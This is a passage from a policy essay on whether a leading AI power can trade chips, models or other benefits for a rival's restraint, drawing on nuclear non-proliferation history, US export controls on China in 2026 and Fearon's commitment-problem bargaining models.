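Clare and colleagues warn that a country could end up more dependent than before if it plans around shared benefits and the leader then withdraws them. They also worry about conditions that would stop a recipient from developing competing models. That worry is reasonable for a poor country that wants its own AI industry, but a leader that offered benefits in return for restraint would be asking recipients not to develop competing models.

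In the worked example, the follower accepted any transfer worth at least 10, whatever form it took. A real follower may care so much about its security that no sum of money would be enough. The dilemma is less severe when the follower is far behind or fears the race itself.

The leader could also offer some control over its own conduct. A veto over certain training runs, or over some military uses of a model, would make a rival safer without making it any better at building AI. In weaker versions of this offer, the leader could give notice of large training runs, let foreign experts add their own safety tests, or invite them to its discussions about releasing a model. These offers seem to suit a close rival better than cash or chatbots would, but the leader's officials are likely to resist a veto strongly because it limits what they can do with their advantage. They would accept advance notice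 more easily, though it may not do much to reassure a government that fears a surprise attack.

Any generous offer may also encourage some other governments that learn of it to start or speed up a frontier programme so that the leader will pay them to stop.

### What the main proposals trade

The report by Clare and colleagues sets out options for sharing AI's benefits rather than drafting a treaty. In the most direct bargain they describe, countries would get access to AI's benefits if they took part in agreements to reduce its risks. In another, frontier states would promise part of their windfall and some useful technology to states that might otherwise pursue risky development of their own. They recommend starting at once with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure, and setting up a forum to discuss anything more ambitious. They also raise the possibility that benefit-sharing is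 redundant because markets will spread AI anyway. A country that expects to be able to buy these benefits will not concede much for them in negotiations.

They are cautious about rivals, suggesting that the United States might offer them limited and conditional benefits if it had reached an extremely dominant position. These would be meant to reassure rivals that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. But by then the United States would have little need of a deal, and its rivals would have few ways of holding it to one.

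O'Keefe (2024) models *Chips for Peace* on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He proposes a coalition, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would regulate AI at home, keep high-risk models from spreading to non-members, and share benefits to make up for the burden of regulation. Most potential members have no frontier programme to give up, so joining would require a fairly small concession, and benefits alone might well be enough to persuade them to join.

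Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty more closely. Article III of that treaty restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with international safeguards. Under Belfield's proposal, a country could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if it complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Only the few countries that dominate the chip supply chain would have to take part. The rule would cover about one in 400,000 chips. A country that planned to leave the agreement could not easily stockpile them, because new generations make old chips uncompetitive within months or years.

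This agreement would offer training-grade computing power in exchange for oversight, not a halt. A member that met the standards could build its own frontier programme, so the agreement would do little for a leader that wanted fewer such programmes. Belfield argues that it would at least give China a path back to advanced chips, which the export controls in force when he wrote in 2024 did not. But he thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, partly because the US fears espionage and China objects to the chip controls. He accepts that critics may say the agreement divides countries unfairly, as they say of the nuclear treaty.

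Belfield also proposes that the US government, its allies and leading companies build frontier models together. Allies would contribute money, chips, researchers and electricity in return for access to the models, either over the project's servers or as weights held by licensed firms. They would probably not get a vote. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted partly by contributions, but he thinks each would risk deadlock or the US being outvoted. He expects Washington to decide after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. He compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's access to technology and contracts reflects what it pays.

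Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He would instead show rivals edited versions of the project's risk assessments and test results, to give them less reason to fear a secret attack. The United States is unlikely to give China a vote if it would not give one even to its closest allies.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty with no transfer of technology or money. It would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Public testers would examine these models during development, and governments would have to pause the work if the testers found an unacceptable risk. The treaty would apply to military as well as civilian models, and it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. Each country would accept limits in return for limits on the other, so the treaty depends on how much each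 fears what the other might build.

Its proposers, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, acknowledge that this may not attract enough states. They consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising further incentives, but include neither in the treaty. Under the trade arrangement, certified states would restrict trade in AI products with states that failed to meet common standards. This is closer to a threat than a gift, and it would work only if the certified states had the larger market.

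### Civilian nuclear help as a test

States have tried this kind of bargain under the Non-Proliferation Treaty since it took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them (Article II) and accept safeguards (Article III). In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them help with it. Article VI also commits all members, including the nuclear-armed ones, to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The help under Article IV is meant to be benefit-sharing, since it should provide electricity and medical isotopes without bringing the recipient closer to a bomb.

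Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether civilian help has that limited effect in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He argued that civilian technology and training make a bomb easier to build, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to try. In the best-known case, India took the plutonium for its 1974 explosion from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. However, the reactor was older than the treaty, and India never joined.

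In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig studied a narrower kind of help: assistance with weapon design, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help with plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Using data for 1951 to 2000, he found that states that received such "sensitive" help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. France gave it to Israel, the Soviet Union to China, and China to Pakistan. Kroenig has argued that states tend to give sensitive help to countries that share an enemy with them, and these suppliers were not giving it in exchange for restraint. His results therefore show the danger of transferring the technology, but provide little evidence about whether a promise of restraint would have held.

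Kroenig was also among the critics who questioned Fuhrmann's findings about ordinary civilian help in a published exchange in 2010. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. He argued that such programmes give a country more of the necessary skills, but also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly. By contrast, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), linked technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency to a greater likelihood that countries would pursue weapons.

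All of this research relies on very few cases, because only a handful of countries built a bomb in the period. A government that secretly wants a bomb also has good reason to ask for civilian help first, which would produce a correlation between help and bombs even if the help made no difference. The case against sharing is stronger for enrichment and plutonium plants than for power reactors, since the plants produce the material a bomb needs.

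The nearest AI equivalents of those plants are computing power for training and model weights, because the recipient can use them to produce new capabilities without the supplier. Access to a model on the leader's servers is more like a reactor that runs on imported fuel. If Miller is right that the cost of sanctions restrains a country with a nuclear industry, it may also restrain a country that depends on foreign AI services. Unlike a reactor, however, an AI model might be able to break into a foreign computer network.

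### Allies, third countries and close rivals

People often disagree about sharing because they imagine different recipients. The Carnegie Endowment places a strategy of control at one end of the range of American policies, which would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of allies. According to a later Carnegie article (2025), a Biden administration rule divided countries into three groups for the sale of advanced chips and the storage of model weights. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, were already unable to buy the chips, and a large group fell in between. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the division is still useful for thinking about offers.

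Allies have assets to bargain with. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply equipment and chips that the United States needs, and Belfield notes that they could in theory join Britain, Canada and France in a project without the United States. He doubts they would, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China, but the possibility still gives them some leverage. They can reasonably ask for access to the newest models, work for their own companies and regular consultation. Britain and Canada also have a historical reason to want firm terms, since they contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

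A leader usually wants third countries to adopt safety rules, guard the chips they import and refuse to host developers who are avoiding regulation elsewhere. In return, it can offer money, infrastructure, older models and computing power for running models, which are worth a lot to these countries and give away little of the leader's advantage. Such offers can attract countries that have poor relations with each other. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. The article is an opinion piece by an admirer of the policy, and joining a framework is a much smaller step than accepting limits on frontier AI.

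A close rival can already produce most of what the leader could safely give it. To persuade China to limit its frontier work, the United States would probably have to accept matching limits, disclose more about its systems, or give China some say over the AI uses it fears most. Defensive tools and money could make such a deal more attractive, but they are unlikely to replace these concessions.

### China's offers to other countries

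China also uses shared technology to win partners. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative made shared benefits one of its three fundamental principles. Clare and colleagues report that China promised to support AI infrastructure in poorer countries and give them access to AI products and services. The United States pledged $100 million for training and wider access through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. A state that sets up such a body can offer other governments a seat in it, but the seat gives them real power only if the body can make decisions.

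Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of their models as *open-weight* models, meaning that anyone can download the weights. Weights are close to the largest transfer of power in the table, yet the companies ask almost nothing for them. A country that has downloaded a model keeps it, so China cannot threaten to take it away. Drezner would not count this as a carrot, but it may still bring China goodwill, more users for its technology and influence over technical standards. Countries that want the next version also depend on the company to release it.

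These releases make some American offers less valuable. A government may prefer a slightly weaker model that it can keep over a better one that Washington can cut off, as it did in June 2026. If the United States asks for safety rules in return for access, countries can avoid those rules by using a free Chinese model.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that US–China rivalry strongly affects how AI's benefits spread to other countries. A third country can use the rivalry by asking each side to improve on the other's terms. But the rivalry is a problem for anyone seeking international control. The nuclear treaty's negotiators largely avoided this problem because Washington and Moscow had first agreed on what they wanted to prevent. Washington and Beijing have no comparable agreement on AI.

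## What withholding can achieve and how long it lasts

The United States has so far offered China almost none of the things that might persuade a close rival to limit its frontier AI work. The main US policy has been to withhold advanced chips. Some supporters of the chip controls simply want the United States to stay ahead. Others think a country that is ahead will get better terms in negotiations, or that the United States could lift the controls in return for limits on Chinese AI.

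### How denial is meant to work

A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or take longer to train large ones, and it can run fewer copies of its models. It also pays more for computing power, because it has to go through smugglers or foreign data centres, or help build a chip industry at home. In the terms of the worked example, the follower's chance of winning falls and its cost of racing rises, so it should settle for less. The leader also gains a concession to offer, since lifting a ban costs no public money and the follower already wants it.

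But a ban can hurt a country badly without changing its policy. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), the student Charlie Andrade borrows a test for whether economic pressure will work from William Norris of Texas A&M University. The target must need the trade more than the country applying the pressure does, and it must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price. The concession must also be small enough for the target to make, since no amount of economic pain will move a state on a matter it considers vital to its survival.

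Andrade thinks the American tariffs and export controls of the past decade failed this test on every count. But much of his evidence is about ordinary goods, such as imports that now come from Vietnam or Mexico instead of China, and advanced AI chips are much harder to replace. The bigger difficulty for chip controls is how much Beijing would have to concede. It might agree to test its models for dangerous abilities in return for better chips, but it would hardly accept indefinite American dominance in advanced technology. Andrade says the controls left it to choose between that dominance and self-sufficiency.

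### The American rules in late 2026

The United States bars sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China, but since January 2026 it has been willing to license an older chip, the H200. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume that it would refuse H200 sales, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it now decides case by case.

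An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as those customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must keep out unauthorised users, including remote ones. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. H200s made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers would apparently incur it, because the tests must take place in the United States.

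Chinese companies also had ways to use better American chips outside China. The Trump administration set aside Biden's three-group rule on chip sales in May 2025, and for about a year it was unclear whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms could buy these chips. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* reports one industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad before the Commerce Department closed the gap. The department did not make data centres stop using the chips they already had.

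According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the November 2026 rule restricting remote access applies to data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It requires a licence once such a company has access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined chip power. About 570 chips at the upper limit of the H200's class would provide that much. Data centres that already supply more have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

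The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. The Commerce Department issued it in a form, often reserved for emergencies, that skips much of the usual rulemaking process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The administration was divided over the rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher restrictions. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) reports that Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had tried to avoid damaging relations with China. Such divisions give a follower another way to respond to denial. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told The Straits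 Times that Beijing now needed to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

### How a follower gets round a ban

Some of the evasion is ordinary smuggling. According to a US indictment described by Anews, smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines, which hid that the real servers had gone to China.

Renting chips remotely may matter more. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If that is roughly right and the United States can enforce the November rule in other countries' data centres, the rule threatens a large part of China's supply. The article also reports a claim by Will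 DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. That would be a serious failure of the controls, but the claim rests on a social media post.

A follower can also copy what a model does without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, a developer sends huge numbers of questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer still needs chips but avoids much of the expensive research behind the original. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the spring of 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. In its memo, the White House also objected that the copying stripped out safeguards, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the campaigns.

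Chip controls do little to stop distillation, because the copier mainly needs access to the model. To prevent distillation, the developer has to refuse customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that in September 2025 the company had barred firms majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, wherever those firms are based. Not releasing a model protects it more completely, but the developer then earns much less from it.

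Distillation can keep a copier close behind a leader, but it is much less useful for overtaking one, because the copier can start only after the original model exists and answers questions.

Scarcity can also make a follower more efficient. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that the controls unintentionally pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently. Its example is DeepSeek's R1, which outperformed several leading American models while using a fraction of the computing power.

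China has been slower to replace the chips themselves. Self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing has been a national goal since 2020, and Andrade says the controls only strengthened Beijing's resolve. But The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate, cited in an Anthropic policy paper, that Huawei's chips will provide only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That percentage could fall even if Huawei makes more chips every year, as long as Nvidia's output grows faster. Anthropic is campaigning for tighter controls and may prefer a low estimate, but the gap is so wide that even a large error would leave China short of domestic chips for some time.

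A follower can also retaliate. China produces about 70 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, and it put its own export controls on them in 2025. China and the United States have since kept a trade truce, with a deadline in January 2027. Bessent warned in June that the United States would respond to any attempt to "weaponise supply chains", though both governments have arguably done this already (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

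Retaliation harms the country that withholds technology and can also weaken its position in AI negotiations. If Washington relaxes its chip rules to keep Chinese minerals flowing, it gives up a concession it might have exchanged for limits on AI. It could end up using much of the controls' bargaining value to restore trade that both countries had before.

### Whether the controls have ever had a price

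Washington does not seem to have offered China chips in return for restraint in AI. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes a "chips for safety" proposal, in which the United States would ease its controls and China would commit to stronger safety measures. The idea failed in 2024, and Singer thinks Washington should reject it again.

The H200 licensing policy, which Trump announced in December 2025, came closest to a relaxation of export controls, but its conditions do not require China to limit, test or report on its models. They protect American supply and keep the chips away from military and unauthorised users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gives the policy's purpose as strengthening national security.

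The same Biden-era rule, known as the "diffusion" rule, did exchange access for conditions, but it was aimed at other countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it would have let some companies build data centres in specified places without further permission, while controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The November rule formally withdrew it.

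The controls have therefore given Washington a standing advantage. It could still trade them later, but Beijing cannot know what would end them. Even when Trump suggested that China might later buy Blackwell chips, he set no condition for it to meet. This uncertainty gives Beijing good reason to keep building its own chips, which reduces what Washington could get in return for lifting the controls.

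### How long the lead is

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

Neither figure directly measures the gap between the United States and China. People use the gap between open and closed models as a rough guide because Chinese companies have released so many open ones. The actual gap is smaller than this suggests if a Chinese company is keeping its best model closed, and larger if an American developer is holding back a model better than any on sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Published tests may also overstate the ability of a distilled model, which can imitate a stronger one on familiar questions but do worse on new ones.

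A follower's lag also differs from the time it will need to catch up. A lag in months usually measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. A bargain depends on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and that could change quickly if the follower lost its rented chips or found a better training method. China Books Review's *Before parity* reports one forecast of catch-up time, from Anthropic's founder, who expected Chinese and open-source developers to replicate Mythos's capabilities within six to twelve months.

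The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years. The lead that Epoch AI measured is seven months, about a seventh as long. After the London conference failed in 1945, it took four months just to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Diplomacy at that pace would take longer than the entire seven-month lead.

The comparison with the atomic monopoly makes the AI lead look shorter than it may be in practice, because the leader can renew it. A country that stays four months ahead for five years has five years in which to negotiate, while the atomic monopoly ended permanently in 1949. But a developer four months behind has a model that is nearly as good, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb at all in 1948. A short lead also leaves little room to stop, since a leader that paused development alone for four months might lose it.

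It is unclear how much of this gap the controls created. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that heads of China's top laboratories had been open about their shortage of computing power, and that some had said they might never catch up. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the laboratories are also short of money. He put OpenAI's value at nearly $800 billion, compared with about $20 billion for leading Chinese companies that had gone public. A developer with that much less to spend would probably have trailed even with unrestricted access to chips.

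### The case for keeping the lead

In a policy paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and using AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for it. It describes computing power as the most important ingredient in frontier models and says that America and its allies already have a substantial lead in it. On this view, their main task is to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

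Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in early 2025, when DeepSeek's success seemed to show that the controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he accepted that DeepSeek had in some respects come close to American models at lower cost, but concluded that the controls had become even more important. If developers can do more with each chip, each chip withheld from China makes a bigger difference.

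He returned to the subject in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Slowing the frontier can be compatible with keeping chips from China. A developer with a rival right behind it risks losing its place if it stops for extra safety tests. Denying chips to the follower could give the leader more room to slow down without taking that risk.

For people mainly concerned about the danger of AI, that is probably the best argument for withholding, but it depends on the leader using its lead in this way. The big American developers are racing one another as well as China. If one slows down, another American company may pass it, and the lead over China will not have led to any extra caution. The argument holds only if the American companies agree to slow down together or a government makes them do so.

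Bessent has offered a more directly diplomatic reason. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he said in May that it was "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead, and that the lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails. The timing partly supports him, since talks revived soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. But Mythos was both a sign of American superiority and a frightening new cyber weapon, so the timing cannot show whether the lead or the fear made China willing to talk. The Los Angeles Times attributes the talks to alarm in both capitals, and China had agreed to an earlier round in 2023.

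### The case for bargaining before parity

Stimson argued that a leader should settle terms before its advantage runs out, and *Before parity* applies a cautious version of that argument to Mythos. It proposes that the United States should let an agreed list of China's most important companies have Mythos search their software for security flaws, in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the searches, under a limit on how much they could use the model. When a new model crossed a defined threshold, its developer would wait while defenders repaired their systems, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models moved ahead.

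This would be a real exchange of access for restraint, and it would give China little power, because China would get repaired software and never hold the tool. But Beijing would have to let engineers from an American company look for weaknesses in some of its most sensitive systems. *Before parity* treats China's record of cyber espionage as a high barrier to trust, and Chinese officials could easily raise the same concern about the proposed inspections.

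The essay also offers less hope for early bargaining than its title suggests. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons, it argues that no credible conversation about governance and control will happen until China has comparable capabilities. It therefore recommends agreeing on a few stabilising rules now and leaving the main settlement until later, whereas Stimson wanted to start with the main settlement.

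Brundage and Werner favour a broader deal in which each government would check that the other keeps its promises, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They agree that the controls have slowed China, but they think the United States is only delaying China's arrival at very powerful AI. China has plenty of skilled engineers and lacks only scale, which brings diminishing returns. If ten times the computing power gives much less than ten times the performance, a large advantage in chips becomes a smaller one in capability.

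They also warn that too much pressure could be dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI threatened the Communist Party's rule, they might bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or rush to build an enormous data centre, which China could probably do faster than the United States. *Before parity* similarly argues that China has more reason to resort to sabotage the further behind it believes it is. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to one of Amodei's earlier essays, accuses him of ignoring the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one country takes to protect itself look like aggression to another.

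Supporters of withholding can reply that China has benefited from negotiating while behind. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is less developed and obtains easier terms. Washington later came to believe that this had happened when China joined the World Trade Organization and in cyber negotiations with the Obama administration. Supporters can also argue that delay is valuable in itself. A delay of a year or two matters a great deal if the most dangerous systems arrive within that time, but very little if they are twenty years away.

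The gaps measured in 2026 are still a matter of months. That fits the view Brundage and Werner put forward in April 2025, that the controls delay China without stopping it, but it also fits Amodei's view that China would have caught up without the controls.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Chinese officials have generally treated American proposals for limits on AI as part of the same policy as the chip controls. The delegations to the 2024 Geneva talks reflected this. Singer notes that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted.

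Jake Sullivan's Chinese counterparts understandably suspected a trap. American companies openly race to build *artificial general intelligence*, meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, while official Chinese strategy puts more weight on using AI in particular industries. Beijing could therefore argue that the Americans were asking it to help contain a danger they had created, while denying it the chips it needed to catch up. A freeze at existing levels would also have left the United States ahead. Remler, who attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China's lack of interest in general intelligence is sincere and thinks China simply fell behind, but that would give it just as much reason to dislike a freeze.

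The two sides reached one agreement that year. In Peru in November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up any technology for it. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. By May 2026, after Mythos, Bessent was promising a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models out of the hands of criminals and other non-state groups.

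At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two countries agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel but left unclear what would count as an incident, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. McGuire thought these modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

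The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent discussed the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

Sharing methods in this way does not require sharing models. One view from a Chinese think tank is that neither side needs to share model parameters, or weights. Singer would also withhold other details, including the techniques testers use to make a model reveal sensitive data and any specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. Talks on these terms are easier to hold because the leader gives away so little, but for the same reason they are unlikely to persuade China to limit what it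 builds.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This is broader than Bessent's account and includes no commitment on weapons.

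Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. HeadTopics reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account of the meeting mentioned chips. The controls did not stop the two leaders from reaching an understanding, but nothing suggests that the controls produced it. Both governments have their own reasons for not wanting software to start a war, and an unwritten promise that cannot be checked is easy for them to make.

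The larger obstacle to trading chips for restraint may be that the United States is not asking for much restraint. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, a month before the deadline for the trade truce. China could then bargain with rare earths and other minerals, and the United States with chips. Unless American policy changes, any deal is more likely to cover those supplies than limits on AI.

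## Whether promises and threats are believed

China might turn down even a generous American offer of chips because the United States might stop supplying them once China had held back its own AI programme. Fearon showed that this commitment problem can prevent a deal even when each government knows exactly what the other wants.

### How a growing lead undermines a deal

Fearon's own model is about war. Suppose a leader and a follower dispute something worth 10 a year, and each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the year before, so the whole stream is worth 100. If they fought now, each would lose 10 by fighting and have an even chance of winning everything, so each could expect 40. Both would prefer a permanent even split, which is worth 50 to each.

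But next year the leader's chance of winning a war will rise to 90 per cent. The follower could then expect to gain 10 from a war and lose 10 by fighting it, which leaves nothing. The leader can therefore demand the whole stream from then on, and the follower will have no reason to resist. The most the leader can give up now is the first year's 10, but the follower can expect 40 by fighting at once, so it attacks.

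In general, the follower attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning now and later, δ is how much next year counts compared with this one, and c is the follower's cost of war, measured in years of the thing in dispute. In the example, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.01.

The follower fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't think the leader is unusually greedy or expect it to attack. Fearon suggests that before 1914 Russia might have wanted to reassure Austria and Germany by promising restraint in the Balkans, but that the promise was not worth proposing because nobody could have enforced it once Russia was stronger. Powell later argued that the same mechanism underlies all three commitment problems Fearon described.

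In the worked example about AI, the follower's 30 per cent chance of the prize is worth 30, and racing costs it 20. Suppose it stops work in return for yearly payments, and after two years its chance has fallen to 15 per cent. Racing would now bring it 15 and still cost it 20, so it would stay out even without payment, and the leader can safely stop paying. The follower can no longer credibly threaten to race once its chance drops below 20 per cent, only ten points below where it started.

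One remedy is for the leader to give away some of its growing strength. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader does something similar when it shares its older discoveries.

But a concession that makes the other side stronger can create the same problem in reverse. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the two countries went to war. According to Fearon, the Finns were reluctant largely because they could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. A leader in AI that hands over training chips or model weights has a similar reason to worry that the follower will use them to demand more.

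### How much trust a deal needs

The worked example assumed that the leader would certainly pay. Suppose instead that the follower thinks the leader will honour its promise with probability b. A promised transfer of S is then worth only bS to the follower, which accepts if

bS ≥ 10.

If the follower is certain of payment (b = 1), both sides will accept any transfer between 10 and 50. If it thinks the chance of payment is 50% (b = 0.5), it needs a promise of at least 20, and at b = 0.25 it needs at least 40. The leader will pay at most 50, so no deal is possible once b falls below 0.2, even though both sides would gain from a deal they could rely on.

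A leader whose promises are doubted can't fix that by promising more. A leader that does not intend to pay can promise 500 as easily as 50, and a very large offer may even make the follower more suspicious. Fearon similarly argues that a listener learns nothing from a statement of resolve when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and gains by being believed.

The follower needs less trust in the leader if it receives some of what it was promised before it stops. In this example, a transfer worth 10 would be enough if the leader delivered it in advance and couldn't take it back. But the transfers a leader can't take back include model weights and chips it has sold, which are among the most dangerous to give a rival.

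A broken promise might also cost the follower far more than the missing payment, because it could be left facing a leader with overwhelming power. It runs the same risk if it races and loses. Suppose that domination by the leader would cost the follower a further L, and that the leader's promise includes leaving it secure. If the leader offers the full 50, the follower should accept when

b ≥ (10 + 0.3L) / (50 + L).

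When L is zero, the threshold is 0.2 as before. As L grows, the threshold rises towards 0.3, the follower's own chance of winning the race. A government that cares above all about avoiding domination should therefore compare the chance that the leader will keep its word with its own chance of winning. Trust therefore matters more for a close rival such as China than for a country far behind.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties. First, a penalty for breaking the promise may seem large today but trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. Second, the people who make the promise may leave office or change their minds, and rivals may expect the prospect of dominance to change them.

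Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure what will happen. China might doubt that AI can give any country lasting dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it to destroy another state. A modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent a war. The promise would also have to last only until China caught up or found another source of strength. This argument is fair as far as survival is concerned, but a follower that wants computing power every year for a decade needs a promise that covers more than that.

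### American promises to Britain

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows how a promise can lose its value once the leading country no longer needs the other side. In 1943 Britain put aside the idea of building its own large plants during the war and sent many of its best people to join the American project. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool the work, and each promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. They left the president to decide Britain's share of any postwar industrial benefits.

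The Hyde Park note of September 1944 was more generous. It provided for full military and commercial collaboration to continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it.

By 1946 the United States had bombs and working plants, and it needed little more from British scientists. Attlee asked for help with a British plant. In April Truman refused, and denied ever signing anything that obliged him to help. On 1 August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which ended most of the exchange with Britain. The law barred the government from sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

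The events follow Fearon's logic, but few of the Americans involved were deliberately cheating an ally. Roosevelt was dead, most members of Congress did not know the secret agreements existed, and Stimson had already had to ask London for a copy of the Hyde Park note. This looks more like Patell and Guest's second difficulty, in which a promise lapses once the people who made it are replaced. Secrecy made the problem worse because Congress could hardly consider a commitment it had never seen.

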